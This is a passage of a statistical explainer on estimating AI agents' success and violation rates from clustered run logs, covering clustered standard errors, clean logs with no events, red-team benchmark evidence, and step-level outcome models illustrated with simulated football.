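Failing that, a coarser label such as the customer organisation can replace the user. A clustered standard error allows any correlation within a cluster, so organisations work as clusters if each user belongs to only one and the organisations are independent of each other. A finer label such as the session doesn't work, because it treats two sessions by the same user as independent. Coarser labels leave fewer clusters, which causes the problems described above.

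If there is no usable label, an analyst can still calculate a worst case, because Σm²/n can't be larger than the number of runs by the heaviest user. If the operator can confirm that nobody made more than 5 percent of the 10,000 runs, then Σm²/n is at most 500, the design effect at ρ = 0.05 is at most 26, and the effective sample size is at least 385. ρ is still an assumption, so showing the result for several values is useful.

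We can also infer the groups from the data. *Inference for Dependent Data with Learned Clusters* (2021) covers data with no natural groups but with a measure of distance between observations. It forms clusters with standard algorithms, then applies cluster-based methods. The distance has to indicate which observations are correlated. Similar wording and times of day may help to identify one person's runs, but two people using the same popular workflow could be grouped together, and one person's runs could be split into several groups if their tasks vary.

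### Grouping prompts by similarity

The same idea applies to prompts. The invented dataset has ten prompts, but if the two with six and nine events were rewordings of each other, it would have only nine clusters. Treating those two as one cluster raises the clustered standard error from 0.091 to 0.116.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect such groups automatically. The method converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups prompts with similar embeddings. The number of groups is unknown, so a Bayesian model averages over many possible group counts and gives more weight to those that fit the results better. The model gives all prompts in a group the same success rate and averages the group rates to get the overall rate.

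They tested the model on four sets of attack prompts, such as requests to repeat a word forever, using two small language models and 25 answers per prompt. Its average error in predicting results on held-out prompts was 4 to 73 percent lower than that of methods that ignored the groups. It performed about as well as a version that used groups labelled by people. Treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, according to the model's estimates.

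The gains in prediction are good evidence that similar prompts produce similar results. They are weaker evidence about new kinds of prompt, because Llewellyn and colleagues split the data so that each group appeared in both the training and test sets. The model was therefore predicting results for prompts similar to those in its training data.

Its new intervals are narrower than the ordinary ones in all eight combinations of model and attack, which is surprising because fewer independent prompts should mean more uncertainty. For one attack on the Mamba model, the ordinary interval is 0.22 to 0.40 and the new one is 0.24 to 0.28. The new intervals are narrower because the statistical model accounts for uncertainty in the rates of the groups that are present, but not for the uncertainty from having drawn these groups rather than others. They therefore suit a claim about a fixed set of topics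 but are too narrow for new topics, for the same reason that 0.031 is too small for new prompts in the invented data.

Giving each group equal weight also changes the quantity being estimated, because ten rewordings of one attack then count as much as a single unusual attack. An evaluator may want this weighting, but should choose it deliberately. For the same attack on Mamba, it lowered the estimated success rate from 0.31 to 0.26, and to 0.20 when people labelled the groups. Assuming a single success rate for each group is also risky, since a small change of wording can determine whether an attack works. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption in future work.

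It is safer to use embeddings only to group similar prompts. The analyst can then calculate a standard error clustered by group, which leaves the target unchanged and allows prompts within a group to have different rates. Repeating the calculation with stricter and looser definitions of similarity shows how much the result depends on the grouping. The groups should be based only on the prompts, because grouping them by outcome would create the correlation that the analyst is trying to measure.

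A high ρ within such groups doesn't prove that shared wording is the cause. Qiu grouped the MATH-500 problems by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. When every sample contained the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, the extra uncertainty disappeared. Evaluators who can fix the mix in advance should do so, then look for correlation in what still varies.

### Choosing a method by the number of clusters

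The number of clusters is a better guide to choosing a method than the number of runs. The boundaries below are approximate because coverage also depends on how unevenly the events are spread. When clusters differ greatly in size, the effective number of clusters is n²/Σm².

| Clusters | Method for a claim about similar clusters |
|---|---|
| 1 | Take ρ from other data or assume a range of values. Otherwise limit the claim to this cluster. |
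| 2 to 9 | Widen the interval using ρ from other data if possible. Otherwise use one average per cluster with the t multiplier, and list the result for each cluster. |
| 10 to 49 | Use one average per cluster, or a clustered standard error with a small-sample correction. Use the t multiplier with either. If the rate is near 0 or 1, use the Wilson interval with n* or a beta-binomial model. |
| 50 or more | Use a clustered standard error or the cluster bootstrap. |

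If the log contains no events, intervals computed from averages, clustered standard errors or the bootstrap all have zero width, however many clusters there are. The analyst then needs a method designed for zero counts.

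## Rare events and logs with no event at all

Evaluators who test for serious violations often end up with a *clean log*, one that contains no events. They can use it to set an upper bound on the event rate, which is the highest rate that would leave a reasonable chance of seeing no events, but they can't conclude that the event is impossible.

### The rule of three

If n runs are independent and each has an event with probability p, the chance of a clean log is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

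(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this *rule of three* in 1983. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, the medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975, and regulators now require it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for more than 30 patients. At n = 30, the rule gives an upper limit of 10 percent, close to the exact 9.5 percent.

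Many programs report a two-sided interval instead, which leaves 2.5 percent in the upper tail and gives about 3.7/n.

The bound is an upper limit on the event rate, so it is a poor estimate of the rate itself. An agent with no events in 100 runs has an upper bound of 3 percent, and an agent with 10 events in 1,000 runs has an estimated rate of 1 percent. Comparing these numbers would make the first agent look more dangerous only because it was tested fewer times.

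### What clustering does to a clean log

The rule of three requires independent runs. In the invented dataset, an evaluator who happened to draw only the four prompts without events would have seen no events in 40 runs. The rule would then have given an upper bound of about 7 percent, although the agent's rate over all ten prompts was 22 percent.

For a larger example, suppose an evaluator makes ten runs on each of 52 *prompt families*, each a group of prompts written from one template. The total is 520 runs, which is also the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Suppose also that the true event rate is 1 percent and the correlation ρ between runs in the same family is 0.1.

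The beta-binomial model gives the chance that a family of m runs has no event. Setting x = 0 in the earlier formula gives

P(0) = B(α, m+β) / B(α, β) = [β/(α+β)] × [(β+1)/(α+β+1)] × … × [(β+m−1)/(α+β+m−1)].

Each factor is the chance that the next run is clean when all earlier runs in the family were clean. The parameters are α = p(1−ρ)/ρ = 0.09 and β = (1−p)(1−ρ)/ρ = 8.91. The first run is clean with probability 8.91/9 = 0.990. After nine clean runs, the tenth is clean with probability 17.91/18 = 0.995, because they suggest that the family has a low rate. The product of all ten factors is the chance that every run in a family is clean, which is 0.932, compared with 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 for independent runs. The chance that all 52 families are clean is 0.932⁵², or 2.6 percent.

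A common shortcut is to divide 520 by the design effect of 1.9 and put the resulting 274 runs into the binomial formula. The three calculations give different answers:

| Treatment of the 520 runs | Chance of a clean log at p = 1% | 95% upper bound after a clean log |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 0.57% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.82% |
| 274 independent runs | 6.4% | 1.1% |

The shortcut overcorrects because the design effect adjusts a variance, while the chance of a clean log depends on how many families have any event. At a rate of 1 percent, we expect 5.2 events in 520 runs. Under the beta-binomial model, they fall in about 3.5 families, so a family with any events has 1.5 on average. The variance depends on the squares of the counts, which gives families with many events extra weight and produces the larger correction of 1.9. For a rare event, the shortcut's bound is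 therefore too high if ρ is right.

When the event is rare, the beta-binomial model makes each family worth

1 + 1/(1+r) + 1/(1+2r) + … + 1/(1+(m−1)r), with r = ρ/(1−ρ),

independent runs. For ten runs at ρ = 0.1, this is 7.0. The 52 families then count as 364 runs, and 3/364 gives 0.82 percent.

### A clean log cannot reveal ρ

The value of 0.1 for ρ was an assumption, and it can't be checked using the clean log, because estimating ρ requires outcomes that differ and all the outcomes in a clean log are the same. Franco, Little and colleagues (2014) note in *Coverage Properties of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* that the estimated design effect is undefined in this case, and treat zero counts as a separate problem.

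A few events hardly help in estimating the design effect. If the 520 runs contain one event, the estimate is 1.0 whatever the true ρ, because clustering requires at least two events. With two events, the estimate is 2.0 if they fall in the same family and 1.0 if they don't.

*Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* deals with the same problem in medicine. Children in three trials received repeated applications of fluoride varnish, and the researchers found no adverse events related to the treatment, so they couldn't estimate how strongly reactions in the same child would be correlated. Instead, they calculated upper bounds on the probability of an adverse event, assuming correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

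An evaluator can do the same, or estimate ρ from data that do contain events. Those data could come from an older agent that still breaks the rule on these prompts, or from counting milder violations as events. Both options are risky because ρ can differ greatly between agents and between events.

At ρ = 1, the effective sample size is the number of families, 52, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/52) = 5.6 percent. This bound is valid for any ρ and any spread of rates, as long as the families are independent draws from the population of interest. A family with event rate x has at least one event in ten runs with probability 1 − (1−x)¹⁰, which is never less than x. The overall event rate therefore can't exceed the share of families that would have an event in ten runs, and observing 52 families with no events puts an upper bound of 5.6 percent on that share.

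The bound of 0.57 percent is the best case, because differences between families can only raise the chance of a clean log. A family's chance of at least one event in ten runs, 1 − (1−x)¹⁰, rises more slowly as its event rate x grows, so concentrating the same average rate in fewer families reduces the expected number of families with an event.

If nothing is known about ρ, the upper bound from this log could be anywhere from 0.57 to 5.6 percent. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running 520 different families once each, which gives a bound of 0.57 percent whatever the value of ρ.

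### The spread of rates near zero

Even with the correct average rate and ρ, the chance of a clean log depends on how the rates are distributed across families. The beta distribution spreads them smoothly, with many families near zero and a few much higher. In another plausible population, the event never occurs in most families and has the same rate in all the others, which could happen if only a few templates give the agent an opportunity to break the rule.

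The table shows 95 percent upper bounds for 52 clean families of ten runs under both assumptions, with the shortcut for comparison:

| ρ | Beta-binomial | Most families never trigger the event | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 0.82% | 0.89% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

With more runs per family, the assumed spread matters more. Suppose each family has 100 clean runs and ρ is 0.1. The beta-binomial bound falls to 0.25 percent, but the bound for the second population falls only to 0.59 percent. In the beta model, many families have low but positive rates, which a hundred runs would probably reveal. In the second population, the families that can trigger the event do so in about a tenth of runs. Ten runs are enough to reveal most of these families, so further runs add little. The remaining risk is that the evaluator drew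 none of them.

Suppose that 2 percent of families trigger the event in half of their runs and the rest never do. The overall rate is then 1 percent, and ρ is about 0.5. An evaluator who draws 52 families gets a log with no events 35 percent of the time. In those cases, the bound for independent runs and the beta-binomial bound at ρ = 0.1 are both below the true rate. A valid 95 percent bound would be too low at most 5 percent of the time.

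Using the right ρ helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. At ρ = 0.5, the beta-binomial bound is 2.0 percent. If the true rate is just above that and most families never trigger the event, the log still contains no events 13 percent of the time.

A Bayesian analysis has to make the same choice through its *prior*, the distribution of plausible rates before seeing the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions when there are no events. For 520 independent clean runs, a uniform prior gives an upper bound of 0.57 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, gives an upper bound of 0.37 percent.

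For clustered runs, the prior for ρ matters even more. The Bayesian model that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives an upper bound of about 3.4 percent for the 52 clean families, mainly because its prior favours high values of ρ. *The Role of Informative Priors* recommends basing the prior on real information, such as results from similar cases, and using the whole posterior distribution in later decisions. The paper argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" because a deliberately cautious bound can backfire in later calculations. This is good advice if similar agents have been tested on similar prompts. Otherwise, reporting results for several priors at least shows how much the choice of prior matters.

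### How much a clean benchmark can establish

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's opinion of a model. She compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate half as large. After n independent clean trials, the odds in favour of the elevated rate are multiplied by

[(1−p)/(1−p/2)]ⁿ.

For 520 trials and a rate of 1 in 100, this is 0.073, so a clean log lowers the odds about 14-fold. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, it is 0.97, and a clean log hardly changes the odds because the log would almost always be clean under either hypothesis.

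Kaur gives the number of independent trials needed for several standards of evidence:

| What a clean result should achieve | Harm rate of 1 in 100 | Harm rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 13,862 |
| Have less than a 5% chance of occurring at this rate | 299 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 92,097 |

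The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every standard at 1 in 100 but for none at 1 in 10,000. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't halve the odds when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any kind of harm is that rare, but for any that is, she recommends looking for other kinds of evidence rather than building a larger benchmark.

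Comparing p with a perfectly safe model, instead of with half of p, would only reduce the number of trials needed by about half. At p = 1 in 100, cutting the odds tenfold would take 230 trials instead of 458. The number of trials would still grow in proportion to 1/p.

Finding no failures in 520 trials is stronger evidence than finding one if the elevated rate is above about 1.3 in 1,000, and weaker evidence if it is below. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, even a single failure favours the hypothesis that the rate is acceptable, because 520 trials would produce about five failures on average at the elevated rate and about three at the acceptable rate.

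Improving a test can be more informative than running it for longer. Suppose a procedure draws out harmful behaviour from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failed attempt then cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. If the procedure succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, one failed attempt would cut those odds by only a third. Estimating the success rate against unsafe models requires trying the procedure on a model known to have the harmful capability, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report such a test. Counting milder harms too raises the event rate, which makes a log with no events more informative, but about a broader category of harm.

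Kaur's sample sizes are for independent trials, and she notes that clustering raises the lowest harm rate a benchmark can address. In the example with 52 families of ten runs, the 14-fold change in the odds shrinks to 6-fold under the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.1, and to 1.3-fold with ρ = 1. Matching the 299 independent trials in the table would take 43 families of ten runs at ρ = 0.1, and 299 separate families at ρ = 1.

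Even a very large benchmark run with no events limits the event rate only for prompts like those in the benchmark. Kaur compared prompts from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the user queries. Deliberate attacks may look more like the benchmark prompts, but she had no large collection of real attacks to test this.

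### Exact intervals on nominal or effective counts

Kaur and survey statisticians disagree about how to account for clustering when using the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. When there are no events, the rule of three approximates this interval's one-sided upper limit.

Kaur advises calculating the interval from the nominal counts, such as 0 in 520, and reporting a separate bound from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial. She advises against using an effective sample size in the interval because the interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually a fraction. The design effect is also an approximation for variances, so it may not give the right binomial probabilities.

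Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, start from the opposite concern, that ordinary binomial intervals don't apply to clustered survey data at all. Ward (2019), in *kg nchs*, describes the steps of their method, usually called the Korn–Graubard interval:

1. Divide p̂(1−p̂) by the estimated variance of p̂, allowing for clusters, to get the effective sample size.
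2. Multiply this by the squared ratio of two t multipliers, one based on the number of observations and the other on the number of clusters.
3. Multiply the result by p̂ to get an effective number of events.
4. Put both effective numbers into the Clopper–Pearson formula.

The formula also works with fractions, so Kaur's first objection matters little in practice. Her second objection is more serious, as the difference between 0.82 and 1.1 percent showed. But the survey method needs only a rate and its variance, so it can handle unequal weights and complicated designs without a model of how rates vary. The US National Center for Health Statistics has used this method since August 2017 to decide which percentages are reliable enough to publish.

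In limited simulations, Graubard and Korn found that their interval had better coverage than intervals based on the normal distribution, a logit transformation or the Poisson distribution. The simulated designs were typical of US household surveys, with a small number of large clusters. Gray, Haslett and Kuzmicich, in *Confidence Intervals for Proportions Estimated from Complex Sample Designs*, wanted to use the method for a New Zealand gambling survey that interviewed one person per household and measured conditions affecting only 0.5 and 1.3 percent of people. Because the design was so different, they first checked the method with their own bootstrap.

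Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) ran a larger simulation in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, and their results point to the estimated design effect as the main weakness. They generated clustered data from a beta-binomial model in 648 combinations of settings and drew 10,000 samples for each. The Clopper–Pearson interval was too wide when they used the true effective sample size, but when they estimated that size directly from the sample, all the intervals they tested contained the true rate too rarely if there was clustering. Estimating a single ρ for the whole sample and calculating the design effect from it gave steadier results. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, and would use Clopper–Pearson only when avoiding low coverage matters more than keeping the interval narrow.

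These results support using an effective sample size when there are enough events to estimate it. They are weaker evidence about very rare events, because the lowest rate tested was 5 percent and the study excluded samples with an estimated variance of zero. In the example of 52 families, the two-sided Korn–Graubard upper limit is about 2.2 percent if two events occur in the same family, but 1.4 percent, the same as for the nominal interval, if they occur in different families. The limit depends so much on where one event occurs that there is good reason to use a borrowed ρ here as well.

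For clean logs, Kaur's advice to model the clustering separately is better, but the nominal interval should not be the main result. If the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.1 is correct and the true rate is just above the nominal bound of 0.57 percent, a clean log occurs 12 percent of the time, so the bound is too low more than twice as often as it should be. The shortcut's bound of 1.1 percent is too high, because a clean log would occur only 2 percent of the time at that rate.

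The survey method can't estimate the design effect from a log with no events, so the software Ward describes uses the nominal sample size, which amounts to assuming independence. In one of his examples, none of 376 doctor's visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44 involved a patient with congestive heart failure. The software gives 0.98 percent as the upper limit of a two-sided confidence interval and flags the result for review by a statistician.

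That limit may be too low, judging by other visits in the same survey. Among Hispanic women aged 65 or over, 3.9 percent of 440 visits involved a patient with heart failure, but those 440 visits gave only as much information as 119 independent ones. If the men's visits gave as little information per visit, the upper limit would be about 3.6 percent.

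## Fitting a model that predicts a run's outcome from its steps

While an event rate describes runs as a group, an *outcome-probability model* estimates the probability that a particular run will succeed, or end in a violation, given what has happened so far. Analysts fit the model to logs and can use it to stop a run that is going badly or to decide when a person should step in.

The analyst turns each step into one row of data. The row holds features of the run at that step, such as how many commands have failed so far, and a label for how the run ended. All rows from one run therefore have the same label. A successful run of 56 steps gives 56 rows labelled "success", although the run succeeded only once.

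4,000 runs of 56 steps each make 224,000 rows. The labels within a run are identical, so ρ is 1 and the effective sample size for the overall success rate is 4,000. But the model has to learn how the probability depends on the state, and each run contains 56 different states. The effective sample size for fitting the model is therefore usually more than 4,000, though still less than 224,000.

### A football game with known probabilities

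Real data can't show how accurate such a model is, because nobody knows the true probability at each step. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) instead uses a simulation of a simplified version of American football, where the true probability is known. Football analysts fit the same kind of model to real games, with one row per play and the winner of the game as the label.

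In the simulated game, the ball starts in the middle of a field four yards long and moves one yard left or right on each play, with equal probability. One team scores a point when the ball reaches the left end, the other when it reaches the right end, and the ball then returns to the middle. The game ends after 56 plays, and a coin toss settles a tie. Under these rules, working backwards from the last play gives the true win probability. If the score is level before the last play and the ball is one yard from the left end, a move left wins the game for the first team and a move right leaves a tie, so that team's probability of winning is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. The probability in any earlier state is the average of the probabilities in the two states that can follow.

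The researchers fitted XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Its features were the play number, the position of the ball and the difference in score. They fitted it to 100 simulated datasets per setting and compared its predictions with the true probabilities in new games.

To control the dependence, they kept K randomly chosen plays from each game and adjusted the number of games to keep the number of rows the same. With K = 1, about 230,000 games contributed one play each, so all the labels were independent. With K = 56, the same number of rows came from 4,101 games, the size of a real dataset covering 16 years of football. The model's accuracy fell steadily as K increased.

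They then worked out how many independent rows would give the same accuracy as complete games:

| Games | Rows | Equivalent independent rows | Share of rows | Equivalent rows per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,050 | 114,800 | 36,120 | 31% | 18 |
| 4,101 | 229,656 | 128,296 | 56% | 31 |
| 8,202 | 459,312 | 387,016 | 84% | 47 |

The paper describes the middle row as eight years' worth of independent outcomes instead of sixteen. This description is easy to misread, because the 128,296 independent rows would have to come from as many different games. A game of 56 plays was therefore worth far more than one independent row.

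This also explains why the model became much less accurate when it was fitted to only one play per game. Keeping one play removed the dependence but cut the data from 229,656 rows to 4,101. The discarded rows had repeated labels, but they included many states that were rare or absent in the remaining rows.

### The design effect for a regression

A simpler model than XGBoost shows why dependence does less damage here than it does to a pooled rate. Take a linear regression with one feature x, measured as the distance from its average. The error in the estimated slope is

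Σxe / Σx²,

where e is the part of each outcome that the regression doesn't explain. Its variance is again a sum over pairs of rows, as in the derivation of the ordinary design effect, but each pair now has the weight xᵢxⱼ. Let ρₑ be the correlation between the errors of two rows from the same run, and ρₓ the correlation between their values of the feature. The same-run pairs then multiply the variance by

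design effect = 1 + (m−1)ρₓρₑ.

Economists call this the Moulton factor, after Moulton's *Random group effects and the precision of regression estimates* (1986). The ordinary design effect is the special case where ρₓ is 1, because a pooled rate weights every row equally.

Suppose ρₑ is 0.8 in the 4,000 runs, and consider two features:

- **Whether the prompt sets a deadline.** This is the same at every step of a run, so ρₓ = 1. The design effect is 1 + 55 × 0.8 = 45, and the 224,000 rows are worth about 5,000 independent ones.
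- **Whether the last command worked.** Code this as +1 for yes and −1 for no. Suppose commands work 60 percent of the time in half of the runs and 40 percent in the others. The average of the feature is then +0.2 or −0.2 in each run, which gives a variance between runs of 0.04 out of a total of 1. With ρₓ = 0.04, the design effect is 1 + 55 × 0.04 × 0.8 = 2.76, and the rows are worth about 81,000.

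The same log therefore gives little information about how deadlines affect a run's outcome and a lot about how failed commands do. Reporting a single effective sample size for the whole model would hide this difference.

The formula can give a value below 1. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) simulated 40 clusters of ten observations with an error correlation of 0.771. For a feature with the same average in every cluster, the slope's variance was 0.229 times its value for independent data (1 − 0.771), because the slope depends only on comparisons within clusters, where the shared part of the error cancels. For a feature that was constant within clusters, the variance was 7.94 times its value for independent data (1 + 9 × 0.771).

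Step number is such a feature when all runs have the same length. It is an extreme case because every step in a run has the same label, so regressing the label on step number alone always gives a slope of exactly zero. This estimate has no sampling error, and it is correct because the average probability of success over all runs is the same at every step. However, it does not help predict how any particular run will end.

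### Errors that are more alike at nearby steps

The Moulton factor treats all pairs of steps in a run as equally correlated. For a model that predicts the probability of an outcome, we can work out the actual pattern of correlation from the fact that correct probabilities have no predictable drift. If the probability of success is 60 percent now, the probability at the next step must also be 60 percent on average, because if we expected it to rise to 70 percent, it would already be 70 percent.

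The error of an early prediction is therefore the error of a later prediction plus the change between them, and these two parts are uncorrelated. It follows that, for steps s < t,

correlation of errors = √(error variance at t / error variance at s).

For example, suppose the error variance is 0.24 at step 10, 0.20 at step 20 and 0.05 at step 50, when most outcomes are clear. The errors at steps 10 and 20 then have a correlation of 0.91, and those at steps 10 and 50 have a correlation of 0.46.

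*An equicorrelation Moulton factor in the presence of arbitrary intra-cluster correlation* (Montes-Rojas, 2016) shows that using average correlations in such cases can give the wrong design effect. Many features also change slowly, so both the feature and the error are most alike at neighbouring steps. Averaging the two sets of correlations separately misses this overlap. In an example like the paper's, errors have a correlation of 0.4 between neighbouring steps and zero otherwise, while the feature has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps and 0.1 on average over all pairs. For 56 steps, the true design effect is 1.71, but average correlations give 1.08. If a feature is constant within runs, average correlations give the right design effect.

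Clustering the standard error by run avoids this problem. It also covers features whose effects differ between runs. Abadie and colleagues describe a regression whose errors are uncorrelated within clusters, but where clustering still changes the standard error substantially.

Economists often remove correlation within clusters by giving each cluster its own constant in the regression, as *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) notes. This doesn't work when every step in a run has the same label, because a separate constant for each run would fit the labels perfectly and leave nothing for the other features to explain.

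### Why the effective size depends on the learner

The Moulton factor doesn't apply exactly to XGBoost, which is not a linear regression. We can see what determines the effective size for XGBoost by imagining that we replace it with a table that has one entry for each combination of play number, ball position and score. Each entry is the first team's win rate in games that reached that state.

Play number 20 occurs only once in a game, so each entry for that play averages outcomes from different games, which are independent. An entry's typical error would therefore be about the same as if all rows were independent, and the effective size would be close to the number of rows. At the other extreme, a model that always predicted the overall win rate would have an effective size equal to the number of games.

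XGBoost lies between these extremes because it puts similar states into groups, which often contain several states from the same game. With more data it can use smaller groups and behave more like the table. This probably explains why the effective share rose from 31 to 84 percent as the number of games grew.

The effective sample size also depends on how we measure error. One lucky win raises all 56 table entries that the game passed through, so their errors are correlated. This correlation doesn't affect the average squared error of the entries. But if we want the average prediction over all entries, the errors add up instead of cancelling, and the effective sample size is again close to the number of games.

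Brill, Yurko and Wyner averaged squared errors state by state, but their printed formula for squared bias compares each fitted model with the truth, so it already includes the variance. Their error measure then adds the variance again. The percentages in the table are based on this measure, and the paper's finding that dependence increases bias as well as variance may partly reflect the double counting.

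Agent logs will probably have a smaller effective share than the simulated football games, because an agent's transcript almost never repeats exactly and any model has to group states that differ. The researchers expect a smaller share for real football for a similar reason. Their simulated games were also independent, whereas agent runs on the same prompt are not. When a model predicts outcomes on new prompts, each prompt is a cluster, so we may learn little from 4,000 runs on 40 prompts about a feature that varies only between prompts.

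### Intervals that miss the true probability

An analyst can also use the bootstrap to put an interval around each predicted probability, by refitting the model to each resampled dataset. Brill, Yurko and Wyner tried three versions with 101 refits each. The row bootstrap draws single plays, and the cluster bootstrap draws whole games. The "randomized" cluster bootstrap, which is the hierarchical version, draws games and then draws 56 plays from each.

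None of these intervals contained the true probability 90 percent of the time. The researchers then drew fewer games for each refit, which makes the refitted models vary more and so widens the intervals:

| Method | Games drawn, as a share of the original | Coverage of the 90% interval | Average width, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row bootstrap | – | 60% | 2.7 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 100% | 71% | 3.6 |
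| Randomized cluster bootstrap | 100% | 76% | 4.2 |
| Randomized cluster bootstrap | 75% | 80% | 4.7 |
| Randomized cluster bootstrap | 50% | 85% | 5.5 |
| Randomized cluster bootstrap | 35% | 90% | 6.3 |

Intervals for a pooled rate usually fail because there are too few clusters. These intervals were based on 4,101 games, so they fail for a different reason. The researchers suggest that resampling covers too small a range because it reuses plays instead of generating new ones. Bias is probably another reason. XGBoost pulls predictions for rare states towards those for common ones, and the bias was largest early in the game, when a big lead is rare. The refitted models share most of this bias, so the spread of their predictions doesn't reflect it.

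Drawing 35 percent of the games widens the intervals, which compensates for the bias but doesn't remove it. Coverage then averaged 90 percent over all states, but was only about 85 percent for states with a true probability near 30 or 70 percent.

We can't simply apply the 35 percent figure to another dataset. The researchers found it by checking which intervals contained the true probability, which they knew only because they had written the rules of the game. In real data, we see whether a team won or lost, but not whether its chance at halftime was 60 or 65 percent. Checking whether the interval contains the outcome doesn't help, because the outcome is always 0 or 1 and an interval from 0.60 to 0.66 contains neither.

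They propose building a realistic simulator from real data, generating artificial games with known probabilities, and using those games to find the right share. This is a lot of work (one of their contacts spent eight months on a football simulator), and the result would be only as good as the simulator.

People who can save the state of an agent's run and its environment can restart the agent from that point many times and count the successes, which football analysts can't do with a game. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, used such restarts to test a model that predicted an agent's future reward during training. They restarted the agent from the same point with different actions and checked whether the model ranked the actions correctly. In household tasks and online shopping, its rankings were close to chance for the steps furthest from the end.

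Checking narrow intervals takes many restarts. If the true probability is 50 percent, an estimate from 100 restarts has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and one from 400 restarts has a standard error of 2.5. An analyst could still average the results over many states to see whether the intervals are roughly wide enough. Old logs can't be checked this way if their environments no longer exist, because the runs can't be restarted.

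### Giving each run the same weight

Pooling the steps of all runs as training rows gives long runs more weight, as in a per-step rate, although each run has only one outcome. A common remedy is to weight each row by 1/N, where N is the number of steps in its run. Liu and colleagues do this by averaging the prediction error within each run when they train a model to predict an agent's success.

In *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics*, Brill, Yee and colleagues (2024) tested this remedy on nearly 492,000 real football plays. Their model predicted how a drive would end. A drive is a series of plays by one team that ends with a score or the loss of the ball, so its plays share an outcome, just as the steps of a run do.

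As a more direct remedy, they also drew one play at random from each drive and fitted a model to those plays, so each model used only one row per outcome. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the models. Weighting each play by 1/N approximates this procedure with a single fit, because each play in a drive of N plays has a 1/N probability of being drawn.

| Model | Typical error, in points scored | Log loss (lower is better) |
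|---|---|---|
| All plays weighted equally | 2.618 | 0.7670 |
| Average of 100 one-play-per-drive models | 2.593 | 0.7521 |
| Plays weighted by 1/N | 2.593 | 0.7506 |

Both remedies improved accuracy slightly, and the weights worked as well as the 100 models. However, the researchers also tested the models on one random play per drive. This test weights plays the same way the two remedies do, so it favours the remedies over the model that weights all plays equally.

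The weights change which probability the model estimates, in the same way as averaging each run's step rate instead of pooling all the steps. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, describe the result as inference about a typical member of a typical cluster.

For predictions during a run, this change can be a serious bias. Suppose that half the runs in a certain state at step 10 succeed at step 12, while the other half struggle on and fail at step 48. The probability of success at step 10 is 50 percent. But the successful runs have weight 1/12 and the failed ones 1/48, so the weighted estimate is

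(1/12) / (1/12 + 1/48) = 80 percent.

The weights depend on the run's final length, which is unknown at step 10. Fitting on unweighted rows gives the correct 50 percent. Weighting by 1/N is therefore better for describing finished runs than for monitoring live ones, unless all runs have about the same length.

Averaging 100 models, each fitted to one step from every run, has the same bias and adds another. Each model has so few rows that it must group states more coarsely. Averaging reduces the models' noise but not the errors they share.

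The effect of weighting on precision depends on how similar the rows in a cluster are. Seaman and colleagues give an example in which half the clusters have one member and half have four. If outcomes within a cluster are independent, weighting each member by 1/N, where N is the cluster's size, makes the estimate of an average 64 percent as efficient as it is without weights. If instead all rows of a run share one label and run length is unrelated to outcome, then with the same cluster sizes the variance of the estimated success rate is 36 percent higher when rows are pooled than when runs have equal weight.

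Brill, Yee and colleagues also checked uncertainty, and their results look much better than those from the simulated game. For each play, they listed the most likely outcomes of the drive until the probabilities added up to 95 percent. These lists contained the actual outcome 83 to 86 percent of the time before bootstrapping. After bootstrapping, they contained it about 96 percent of the time for all three models, even for the unweighted model with the row bootstrap. The researchers concluded that the limited data had caused more of the original shortfall from 95 percent than the dependence had.

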